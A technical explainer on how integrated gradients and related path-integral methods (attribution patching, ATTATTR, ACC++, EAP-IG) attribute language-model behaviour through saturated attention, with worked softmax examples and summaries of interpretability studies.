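# Integrated gradients for attributing behaviour through saturated attention

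## Why saturated attention hides influence from a gradient, and what a path integral recovers

Integrated gradients (IG) divides a chosen output of a neural network among the parts that produced it, giving each part a number, called an attribution, for how much it contributed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and tried it on image, text and chemistry models, where the parts were pixels, words and atoms. Researchers now also apply it to quantities inside language models.

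The way to get such numbers with the least computation is to take a single gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a part changes very slightly. IG averages the gradients at many points on a path from a reference state to the actual state. This takes more computation, but it is worthwhile where a single gradient misleads, as it does for attention in language models. An attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token hardly responds to a tiny change, even if a larger change would redirect it and alter the model's answer.

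### What an attention head computes

Transformer language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector for each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer computes its output from the stream and adds it back, while the stream itself does no processing.

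Attention heads move information from one token's residual stream to another's. At every position a head computes a query, a key and a value, each by a linear map of the residual stream. To update a given token, the head takes that token's query and forms its dot product with the key of every token it can look at, usually divided by a constant. These products are the attention scores, written z. The softmax function turns them into attention weights p:

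p_s = exp(z_s) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, applies one more linear map and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head reads from is separate from what it reads there. Queries and keys determine which tokens it reads from, and values determine what it reads. Saturation is a problem in the choice of tokens.

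Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so the weights depend only on the differences between scores. With two tokens there is one difference, d, and the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, so the weight on the first token is σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

### Activation patching and its gradient shortcut

To learn whether an internal part of a model matters, a researcher can change it and watch the output. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates this with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The original is called the clean prompt, and the altered version is called the corrupted prompt. The difference between the model's logits for the two names measures the behaviour. A logit is the raw number a model assigns to a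 possible next token before it computes probabilities.

Activation patching runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces one internal activation with its value from the clean run, and measures how far the logit difference moves towards the clean answer. Much of the model's computation, such as recognising English or predicting that a name comes next, is the same on both prompts, so the comparison isolates the part that tracks who gave the bag.

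The trouble is cost, since each patch needs its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model. Nanda's answer is attribution patching, which assumes that the output M depends on each activation a along a straight line:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂M/∂a

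Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every activation in the model. For every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that this reduces computation about 30,000-fold. Kramár and colleagues reverse the direction, inserting corrupted activations into the clean run and taking the gradient there. When attention is saturated, the two directions can fail in opposite ways.

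Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use a Taylor expansion to write out the error in the straight-line estimate. If δ is the difference between the two activations and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output at the starting point, the error is ½ δᵀHδ plus a remainder of third order in δ. Both terms are small when the curve is gentle or the step is short. But the softmax has long flat stretches joined by a steep one, and a patch can easily cross from one to another, which can make the error large.

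### How the softmax removes the gradient

The derivative of the softmax is easiest to get through its logarithm. Since log p_s = z_s − log Σ_k exp(z_k), the derivative of log p_s with respect to z_j is 1 − p_j when j and s are the same token and −p_j when they differ. Multiplying by p_s gives

∂p_s/∂z_j = p_s (1[j = s] − p_j)

where 1[j = s] equals 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.

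An attention weight p changes with its own score at the rate p(1 − p). This rate peaks at 0.25 when the weight is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 at a weight of 0.9, about 0.01 at 0.99 and about 0.001 at 0.999. The weight on token s changes with the score of a different token j at the rate −p_s p_j, which is also close to 0 when one weight is close to 1, because all the other weights are then close to 0. Backpropagation multiplies the signal from later layers by these derivatives before passing it to the queries, the keys and the earlier components that shaped them, so almost none of the signal reaches them through the attention pattern.

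Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, carry the chain rule one step further, to the model's output. Let g_k be the rate at which the output changes with the weight on token k. Then

∂M/∂z_j = p_j Σ_k p_k (g_j − g_k)

The formula also gives zero when the tokens that share the attention all carry the same information, because their g values are equal and the differences cancel, however evenly the weight is spread. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. In their example, a head splits its attention equally between two tokens with identical values and ignores a third token with a different value. Removing either of the first two scores shifts weight to the other and leaves the head's output unchanged, while removing both changes the output.

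Saturation and self-repair are easy to confuse. For example, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) credits Edin and colleagues with the view that easily saturated softmax gradients are a major reason gradient attribution fails in language models, but their proof is about tokens with matching contributions. The difference affects which remedy to choose. Under saturation, activation patching of one score has a real effect that the gradient misses. Under self-repair, the patch itself has almost no effect, so averaging gradients along its path cannot find one either.

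Nanda expected this second failure, predicting that attribution patching would work badly on circuits with a few crucial attention weights near 0 or 1. Kramár and colleagues then found it in the open model Pythia-12B. They ranked components by their true patching effect and again by the gradient estimate. Many queries and keys with large true effects ranked far lower by the gradient estimate, and for many of these, patching changed an attention weight substantially. When the researchers recomputed the softmax exactly and kept the gradient for everything after it, most of the missed queries and keys moved back up. Only the treatment of the softmax had changed, so this is good evidence that approximating the softmax with a gradient caused the misses, at least on the prompts they tested.

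### The definition of integrated gradients

Let F be the output of interest as a function of several variables, x the actual values of those variables and b the baseline, the reference values at which the path starts. The attribution to variable i is

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual state. The integral is the average gradient along that line. IG multiplies a difference by a gradient, as attribution patching does, but it uses this average instead of the gradient at one end of the line.

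The average has a property that the single gradient lacks. Write h(α) for the value of F at the point α of the way along the line, so that h(0) = F(b) and h(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

h′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − b_i) × ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that the integral of h′ from 0 to 1 is h(1) − h(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the attributions. Hence

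Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(b)

The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state that it holds if F is differentiable along the path and its gradient is integrable. Softmax meets these conditions. Completeness also holds when there are isolated corners, such as the one in the common activation function ReLU (which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise).

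Sundararajan and colleagues started from a requirement weaker than completeness, which they call sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. A plain gradient fails this requirement. Their counterexample is F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Along the path from baseline to input, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying that average by the input difference of 2 gives an attribution of 1. Completeness guarantees sensitivity because when only one feature differs, every other feature's attribution is zero, so that feature's attribution must equal the whole change in output.

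Completeness fixes the total and leaves the shares open. Any smooth path from b to x yields attributions with the same sum. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, where the straight-line rule goes by the name of Aumann–Shapley. According to the theorem, path methods are the only ones that always satisfy completeness together with three further conditions:

- a variable on which F does not depend gets zero
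- the attributions of a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sums of their attributions
- two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions

Among single paths, only the straight line also treats interchangeable variables alike. This is a reasonable argument for it, but a weaker one than completeness. Suppose the function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). IG gives all the credit to the first number. Raising the numbers one at a time and averaging the credit over both orders gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

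### A head with two tokens

The smallest attention head that can saturate reads from two tokens, A and B. Let d be the score of A minus the score of B, and let the output of interest be the weight on A, which is σ(d). On the corrupted prompt, d = 0 and the weight on A is 0.5. On the clean prompt, d = 8 and the weight is 0.9997, so the true change is 0.4997.

The gradient at the clean prompt is 0.9997 × 0.0003, or about 0.000335. Multiplying it by the difference of 8 gives an estimate of about 0.003, which is too small by a factor of roughly 186. Ranking components by this estimate would place this head among the irrelevant ones.

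IG, with the corrupted prompt as its baseline, replaces the endpoint gradient with the average along the path. Substituting u = 8α makes the integral exact:

8 × ∫₀¹ σ′(8α) dα = ∫₀⁸ σ′(u) du = σ(8) − σ(0) = 0.4997

| Share of the path covered (α) | Score difference d | Weight on A | Gradient at this point | Change recovered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5000 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.8808 | 0.1050 | 0.3808 |
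| 0.5 | 4 | 0.9820 | 0.0177 | 0.4820 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.4975 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.4997 |

The first quarter of the path accounts for 76 per cent of the change, and the last quarter for less than half a per cent. Attribution patching from the clean side samples the gradient only once, at the end of the path. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) reported a similar pattern in an image classifier, Inception-v3, in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They faded a photograph in from plain grey and tracked the classifier's score for the correct label. Most of the rise came in the first third of the path, and after that the score stayed nearly constant.

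Taking the gradient at the corrupted prompt does not fix the estimate. At d = 0 the gradient is 0.25, so the estimate is 0.25 × 8 = 2, four times the true change, even though an attention weight can change by at most 1. Nanda regards such overestimates as tolerable in a first search, since activation patching can check the leading candidates and discard the false ones. Underestimated components are not among those candidates, so they are never checked. Sometimes the gradient is close to zero at both ends. If the corrupted prompt makes the head attend firmly to B, so that d = −8, the weight on A changes by 0.9993 between the prompts, but the gradient estimate is about 0.005 from either side. The path still crosses the steep region around d = 0, so the integral returns 0.9993.

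The path also determines how the credit divides between the two scores. Suppose the difference of 8 in the example arises because A's score rises from 0 to 4 and B's falls from 0 to −4. On the straight path, IG gives each score 0.2498. Raising A's score first and then lowering B's would give A's score 0.4820 and B's 0.0177. The total is the same, but B's score would look unimportant only because it changed after the head had saturated.

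In a real model, the output of interest lies beyond the head. If shifting all the attention from B to A would raise the logit difference by 3, and everything after the head is linear, the true effect is about 1.5 and the clean-side gradient estimate is 0.008. Real networks are not linear after the head, so the softmax is only one source of error. Zhang and Wang trace the dominant error of attribution patching to the downstream network. For neurons, they compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network's output along the patch. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with the neuron's own. That comparison did not cover queries and keys, where using the exact softmax helped Kramár and colleagues so much. Still, it shows that the two-token head explains one large class of misses but not the error of a whole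 model. Completeness still applies when F is the model's final output, because the integral then includes the effects of every later layer.

### What the formula leaves to the user

Sarpong and Commey hold that every feature-attribution method makes assumptions, and whoever applies IG must choose several of them. One is which quantity to vary. The head's output is linear in its attention weights, so an attribution to the weights never passes through the softmax. In the linear case above, a single gradient gives the correct attribution of 0.4997 times 3, or about 1.5. But this attribution doesn't show which query, key or earlier component produced the weight.

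Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, apply IG to what feeds into the softmax. They take one attention weight as the output F, use IG to rank the upstream contributions to the scores, and remove the highest-ranked ones until the weight falls below a threshold. An earlier version of their method used a linear substitute for the softmax. With the new version, the average trace on John and Mary sentences in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, shrank from 7,086 connections to 215. The new version also defines its candidate contributions more finely, so the better treatment of the softmax can be credited with only part of that reduction.

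Varying something further upstream changes the path. If the query and the keys both grow in proportion to α from zero, the score difference in the example grows as 8α². It reaches 2 at the halfway point, compared with 4 if the scores had moved in a straight line. The total is still 0.4997, but the steep part of the sigmoid takes up more of the path.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the corrupted prompt had left the head at d = 6, both the true change and IG's attribution would have been 0.002. That value is correct for this pair of prompts, but it is a poor guide to whether the head matters at all. Completeness holds relative to whichever baseline is chosen, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

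The last choice is the number of steps, m. The integral above is exact because the sigmoid's derivative has a known antiderivative. For a full model, a program has to approximate the integral by adding up gradients at m points on the path. If m = 1 and the only point is the input, the result is the same gradient times difference as before, 0.003.

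## Scoring individual attention connections

An attention connection is one token reading from another through one head. Its weight measures how strongly the head reads, but not whether this affects the answer. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that a model can make nearly identical predictions with quite different attention weights.

IG can score connections in two ways. Self-attention attribution divides the model's answer among its attention weights to show which connections carried information the answer depended on. Integration over attention scores divides one attention weight among the earlier components that produced it, which shows why the head attended to a particular token. The two methods can give sharply different results for the same head.

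### Dividing the answer among attention weights

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) introduced self-attention attribution, or ATTATTR, in *Self-Attention Attribution*. They worked with BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Let A stand for all the attention weights in one layer, with a matrix A_h for each head h. Row i and column j of the matrix hold the weight that token i places on token j. Let F(A) be the model's output, such as the probability of the correct label, as a function of these weights. The attributions for head h are

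Attr_h(A) = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A_h dα

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. This is the ordinary IG formula with attention weights as the variables and zero as the baseline. Hao and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps:

Attr_h(A) ≈ A_h ⊙ (1/20) Σ_k ∂F((k/20)A)/∂A_h, for k = 1 to 20

A program first runs the model normally and stores the layer's attention weights. It then multiplies all of them by 1/20, runs the rest of the model and computes the gradient with respect to each weight. It does the same at 2/20, 3/20 and so on up to the actual weights, averages the 20 gradients for each weight and multiplies the average by the weight itself. The program repeats this procedure separately for each layer.

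The path starts after the layer's softmax, so a weight of 0.9997 is as easy to score as a weight of 0.5, but the layer's queries and keys receive no attribution. Later layers still compute their attention from the altered residual stream, so their softmaxes lie between the scored weights and the answer.

Scaling the weights takes the model through states it could not otherwise reach. Halfway along the path, weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003 become 0.49985 and 0.00015, which sum to 0.5. No set of scores can produce such a row, because softmax weights always sum to 1. (Whether zero weights are a sensible baseline is a separate question.)

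ATTATTR measures how much a connection contributed to the output, not whether the choice of token mattered. The two-token head from the previous section has a weight of 0.9997 on token A. Suppose that everything after the head is linear, that full attention to A adds 3 to the logit difference and that full attention to B adds nothing. ATTATTR then gives 2.999 to the connection with A and zero to the connection with B. If B instead carries the same information as A, so that full attention to either adds 3, the connection with A still gets 2.999, although the head would have contributed 3 with any split of attention between the two tokens.

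Completeness holds for each layer, meaning that the attributions of all its heads and token pairs add up to F(A) − F(0), the actual output minus the output with that layer's attention set to zero. This requires scaling all the heads in the layer together, which also ensures that heads that duplicate each other get credit. Suppose two heads each supply a signal of 1, and the output is their sum capped at 1. Scaling one head up from zero while the other stays at full strength never changes the output, so each head gets an attribution of zero. Scaling both together raises the output from 0 to 1 over the first half of the path, and each head gets an attribution of one half.

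### What the BERT experiments found

Hao and colleagues tested ATTATTR on a version of BERT with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. They fine-tuned it separately on four English datasets. The task in MNLI and RTE is to judge whether one text follows from another, in SST-2 whether a film review is positive, and in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Each head's score was the largest attribution among its connections on each example, averaged over held-out examples. Removing the two highest-scoring heads from every layer made accuracy collapse, while keeping only those two preserved most of the accuracy. Ranking heads by average attention weight produced much weaker contrasts, so the attributions identified important heads better than the weights did.

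They also compared ATTATTR with a method based on a Taylor expansion, which ranks heads using a single gradient per example. With only 10 per cent of the heads left, accuracy on MNLI was near 60 per cent under the ATTATTR ranking and near 40 per cent under the Taylor ranking. MNLI has three possible answers, so guessing gets about 33 per cent. The gap would be expected if averaging gradients helps, but the two methods also combine gradients into head scores differently, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap comes from averaging.

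Hao and colleagues drew attribution trees for single examples. To build a tree, they summed each connection's attributions across the heads of a layer, then followed the strongest connections down from the top-layer position that BERT's classifier reads. The tree shows which words the model appears to combine at each layer. It is a hypothesis about a route through the model, because the procedure scores each layer separately and never tests a whole branch. They also changed BERT's predictions on other inputs by using the highest-scoring connections as attack patterns, which is more direct evidence that the connections matter.

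### How later researchers used and changed the method

Sarpong and Commey name two methods other than ATTATTR as the standard ways to explain a transformer: attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, and relevance propagation, which distributes the output backwards through attention and feed-forward components. Path integration over attention still spread to other kinds of model. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) applies it to vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, and combines it with a variant of rollout.

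Researchers have disagreed about which attention weights should be scaled together. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) describes the path as simulating the pruning of a specific head. Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026), in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*, also read the method as scaling one head at a time. They object that the other heads stay active, so the output with a head scaled to zero depends on which head it is, and that skip connections carry the input past the attention layer. They conclude that completeness no longer holds consistently. It does hold for each head relative to that head's own starting output, but because those outputs differ, scores are hard to compare across heads.

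They built a model that avoids the problem. It uses eye and head movements recorded by a glasses-like device to detect when people switch tasks. The model has one attention head and no skip connection around it, so zero attention gives the same output for every input. Someone studying an existing language model cannot make that change.

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, interpreted ATTATTR as scaling attention in every layer at once. They point out that attention in higher layers depends on attention in lower ones, and setting all of it to preset values removes that dependence. A lower connection's attribution then leaves out its effect on where later heads attend. Their correction scales one layer and lets the others compute their attention as usual, which is close to Hao and colleagues' original method.

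Their experiment is therefore a useful test of how much the difference matters. They took a question-answering model and tested whether attributions on one example could predict its behaviour after an edit to the passage. For instance, if the question is whether two films are both documentaries, the attributions are used to predict whether the model's answer will change when the passage is edited to call one of them a romance. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

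| Type of question | Number of original examples | All layers scaled together | One layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no comparisons | 50 | 66.0 | 84.0 |
| Questions that need two facts | 50 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Questions with misleading sentences added | 276 | 69.4 | 70.0 |

The gain is large only for yes/no comparisons, where it amounts to nine examples. Ye and colleagues also chose the cutoff that gave each method its best accuracy, so all the figures are somewhat too high. Ordinary IG on the input tokens still reached 72 per cent on the yes/no comparisons. Scoring pairs of tokens seems to help when the model has to relate a question to a passage.

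Multiplying by a gradient also gives each connection a sign, which the attention weight lacks. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the input with the largest score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction that the sign implied. Across six tasks, raw attention weights were among the worst performers, because they are never negative and cannot mark an input that suppresses the answer. Attention multiplied by its gradient did much better. Liu and colleagues class ATTATTR as a method of this kind but tested only a single gradient, so their result supports using gradients but provides little evidence about averaging them.

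### Whether averaging still helps after the softmax

If the model were linear after the attention weights, one gradient would be enough. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how far real models depart from linearity. They studied four open language models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters on translations that need context, such as choosing the right German pronoun for "it". In three heads of one model, they set the attention weight on a chosen connection to values from 0.01 to 0.99 and computed the gradient at each value.

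The gradient changed steadily with the attention weight when averaged over the dataset, but on individual examples it rose and fell, and sometimes changed sign. A single gradient can therefore give the wrong sign for one prompt even when the path avoids the head's own softmax. Maka and colleagues kept the weights in each row summing to 1, so their path differs from ATTATTR's, but the same later layers make the gradient vary along both paths.

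The single gradient worked fairly well for ranking heads over a whole dataset. Maka and colleagues used it to predict which connections would improve translation if the head put 99 per cent of its attention on them, then checked the predictions by forcing the weight to that value. They did not multiply the gradient by the current weight, because they wanted to find connections that the model could use more. Testing only the highest-ranked candidates, about 3 per cent of the total, cut the computation by more than 96 per cent.

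The choice of output greatly affected the quality of the ranking. A loss that compared the probability of the right word with that of the most likely wrong alternative gave an average precision between 0.45 and 0.68 across seven tests, where 1 means that every helpful connection ranks above all the others. A loss based on the right word alone stayed below 0.04 in six of the seven. Many connections probably raise the probability of all the candidate words together, and the comparison cancels that shared effect. Users of ATTATTR also have to choose which output to use as F.

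High attention weights were a poor guide to importance here as well. In the smaller EuroLLM model, some heads attended strongly to a plausible cue, yet reducing that attention to 0.01 caused no clear loss of accuracy. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads serve the same function.

Any method that works on attention weights also faces a practical obstacle. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that fast implementations such as Flash Attention compute the weights as needed and never store the full matrix. ATTATTR has to scale those weights, so it needs a slower implementation that exposes them.

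### Dividing one attention weight among its causes

Franco and colleagues use IG to trace one attention weight back through the softmax to its causes. Their method, ACC++, first splits the attention scores into parts. A head's query and key maps combine into one matrix, and the score for a pair of tokens is the product of the reading token's residual stream, this matrix and the other token's residual stream. A singular value decomposition breaks the matrix into pairs of directions, one for the reading token and one for the token it reads from, and each pair adds a term to the score. The residual stream is also a sum of what earlier components write, so they define a candidate as what one earlier component writes along one direction. With 100 earlier components and 64 directions, a head has 6,400 candidates.

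They search the query and key sides separately. They hold the keys fixed while splitting up the reading token's query, then hold the query fixed while splitting up all the keys, including those of competing tokens. With one side fixed, the candidates' contributions add up exactly to the scores. Each search accounts for the whole attention weight, so adding the two sets of attributions would count that weight twice.

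Let c_ij be the contribution of candidate i to the score of token j, after division by the usual constant, and let s be the token whose attention weight needs explaining. The path multiplies all the scores by t, which goes from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the head attends equally to every token it can see, and at t = 1 it has its actual weights. In between, the weights p_j(t) always sum to 1, unlike those on ATTATTR's path. Applying the softmax derivative from the previous section to each candidate gives

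IG_i = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) × (c_is − Σ_j p_j(t) c_ij) dt

The sum over j accounts for competition among tokens by averaging what the candidate adds to every score, weighted by the attention each token has at that point on the path. A candidate that raises every score equally gets zero, because adding the same amount to all scores doesn't change the softmax output. A candidate that leaves the chosen token's score unchanged but lowers another token's score gets a positive attribution. By completeness, the attributions add up to the actual weight minus 1/n, where n is the number of tokens the head can attend to.

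Since the weights sum to 1, the bracket also equals Σ_j p_j(t)(c_is − c_ij). A candidate is therefore credited for favouring the chosen token over each other token, in proportion to the attention that the other token still receives. At the end of the path, a saturated head places almost no attention on the other tokens, so a single gradient taken there is small and dominated by whichever of them has the most attention left.

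For example, suppose tokens A, B and C have scores of 8, 4 and 0, so the weight on A is 0.982. Three candidates produce these scores. The last column gives the actual fall in the weight on A after removing each candidate alone.

| Candidate | Adds to A | Adds to B | Adds to C | Single gradient at the actual scores | IG | Fall in weight on A if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 0.053 | 0.289 | 0.251 |
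| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.096 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −8 | 0.003 | 0.263 | 0.486 |

Candidate 3 suppresses C. Without it, C would tie with A and the weight on A would fall by half. The single gradient ranks candidate 3 last because C's weight is already close to zero. IG gives candidate 3 nearly three times as much credit as candidate 2, because C still takes weight from A early on the path. But IG also ranks candidate 1 slightly above candidate 3, although removing candidate 3 lowers the weight on A more. The rankings can differ because IG divides the rise in A's weight from equal attention to its actual value among the candidates, rather than measuring the effect of removing each one.

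With only two tokens, averaging would change the size of the attributions but not their order, because each candidate's credit would be its contribution to A minus its contribution to B, multiplied by the same number for every candidate.

Franco and colleagues approximate the integral using the trapezoidal rule with 64 steps. This rule joins the gradients at neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the area under them. The formula uses only scores and contributions from one ordinary run of the model, so the steps don't require further runs or a corrupted prompt.

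ACC++ then removes candidates in order of attribution, recomputing the attention weight with the exact softmax after each removal. It stops when the weight falls below a threshold. For sentences like the one about John and Mary, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight that equal attention would give, or 0.125 when the head can see 20 tokens. ACC++ doesn't re-rank the candidates after each removal, so the removed set is sufficient to bring the weight down but may not be the smallest such set. To trace a whole circuit, ACC++ starts from components that directly affect the answer and works backwards, repeating the search for each attention connection it finds.

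### What the traced circuits revealed

The circuits had fewer connections than those of the earlier method in all eight combinations of model and task that Franco and colleagues compared. On a task about choosing a gendered pronoun, the circuits for Gemma-2 2B averaged 7 connections, down from 806. Most of the signals between components used a single direction. Removing these signals on John and Mary sentences affected performance more than removing random ones, although the residual stream barely changed. This suggests that the traced signals matter for the answer as well as for the attention weights.

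The traces also show that one head can attend to the right token for different reasons. GPT-2 Small has a head that attends to the correct name and copies it to the output. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name, "Kelly", comes second. Four earlier heads mark it with a signal that an automated procedure described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the copying head uses that signal to locate the name. When the correct name comes first, the same head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. ATTATTR could show that this head's connection to the name mattered in both cases, but not that the reasons differed.

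Circuits in GPT-2 Small changed mainly with the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M changed more with the wording of the sentence. mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but the signals often differed.

The descriptions of the signals are less reliable than the traces. A language model wrote each description from the contexts where the signal was strongest, and a language-model judge tested whether it fitted those contexts better than random ones. By this test, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. The tracing can identify a feed-forward layer as the source of a signal but not what caused that layer to produce it, and the threshold is a rule of thumb.

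### Choosing between the two procedures

Applying ATTATTR to one layer at a time, with all its heads scaled together, shows which connections carried information into the answer, even when the heads being scored are saturated. Integrating over a head's attention scores shows why it attended to a particular token, because the explanation lies in the queries and keys, which ATTATTR leaves out. When both questions matter, it makes sense to start with ATTATTR, since explaining an attention weight is of little use if the connection had no effect on the answer.

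Neither procedure shows what would happen if a head attended to a position that now gets almost no attention. ATTATTR multiplies by the connection's current weight, which is near zero, and the score path ends at the head's existing attention pattern. Changing the weight and rerunning the model, as Maka and colleagues did, would show the effect.

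## Scoring connections between components with EAP-IG

ATTATTR scores links between tokens within a layer, and ACC++ explains one attention weight at a time. To map the whole mechanism behind a behaviour, a researcher also needs to know which components supply information to which later ones. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all these links with a single backward pass. EAP-IG instead averages the gradients along a path, which produces much better circuits on some tasks but no improvement on others.

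### The model as a graph

A circuit is part of a graph that describes all the computation in a model. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) use the input embeddings, attention heads, feed-forward layers (also called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) and output logits as the graph's nodes. Every component reads the sum of all earlier outputs from the residual stream, so an edge runs from each node to every later node.

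GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by one MLP. Each head has separate inputs for its query, key and value, so a component that feeds into a head has three edges to it. The embeddings count as one source and each layer adds 13 more, so each of the 36 head inputs in a layer receives 1 + 13l edges, where l is the number of earlier layers. In total, 31,320 edges go into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits.

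An edge joins two components, whereas an attention connection joins two tokens. An edge's score usually adds up the contributions from all token positions.

### Scoring every edge with one gradient

Testing 32,491 edges by activation patching takes a forward pass for each edge on each pair of prompts. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects at once by applying attribution patching to edges. Let a_u be the output of node u on the clean prompt, a′_u its output on the corrupted prompt, and r_v the input of node v. The score of the edge from u to v is

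EAP(u→v) = (a′_u − a_u) · ∂L/∂r_v

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. L is a loss, meaning a number that rises as the model does worse. For a measure of success M, such as the logit difference, L is simply −M. A positive score therefore predicts that corrupting the edge would harm the behaviour.

The formula uses the gradient at the input of the receiving node, v. Because that input is a sum, a small change in one of its terms has the same effect as an equal change in the total, so all the edges into v share one gradient. GPT-2 Small has 157 node outputs and 445 node inputs. Two forward passes give the differences in the outputs, one backward pass gives the gradients at the inputs, and a dot product for each permitted output–input pair gives all 32,491 scores.

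Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the largest absolute scores and checked how well they matched circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. They mainly compared EAP with ACDC, an automated procedure that tests edges by activation patching and removes those with little effect. EAP recovered the known circuits better on two of three tasks and used far less computation.

The scores were poor estimates of activation patching. On a task about completing Python documentation, they explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true effects. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are. The slope alone does not support this. Explaining 27 per cent of the variance implies a correlation of 0.52, which would give a slope of 0.52 even if the estimates and the true effects had the same spread.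 The estimates were mostly scattered, with large overestimates for a few edges.

Some of the worst overestimates were for edges leaving the embeddings. As the researchers gradually moved such an edge from its clean value to its corrupted one, the effect fell further and further below the linear estimate from the clean gradient.

Saturated attention causes the opposite error. In the two-token head from the first section, the gradient passes through a softmax whose slope at the clean prompt is 0.000335. That factor multiplies the score of every edge into the head's query and key inputs, so EAP ranks all of them low. Edges into the value input bypass the softmax and keep their scores. The resulting circuit can include the head and the information it copies but omit the edges that determine which token it attends to.

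### The EAP-IG procedure

Hanna and colleagues noticed that EAP has the same form as an older method for scoring input tokens, which multiplies the difference from a baseline by one gradient. IG had already improved on that method, so they made the same change to EAP. Their procedure for one pair of prompts is as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output a′_u of every node.
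2. Run it on the clean prompt and store every output a_u.
3. Take the token embeddings of the two prompts, e (clean) and e′ (corrupted), and form the blend e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) for each k from 1 to m.
4. Run the model forward on each blend, compute the loss, and run backward to get the gradient at every node's input.
5. Average the m gradients for each input.
6. For every edge, take the dot product of a′_u − a_u with the average gradient at r_v.

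As a formula,

EAP-IG(u→v) = (a′_u − a_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L/∂r_v at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′), for k = 1 to m

EAP-IG blends the two prompts as embeddings because two vectors always have a midpoint, even though no text lies halfway between "key" and "keys". The prompts need to have the same number of tokens so that each embedding can be paired with one from the other prompt. At each step, the model computes all other activations from the blended embeddings as usual, including the heads' attention patterns.

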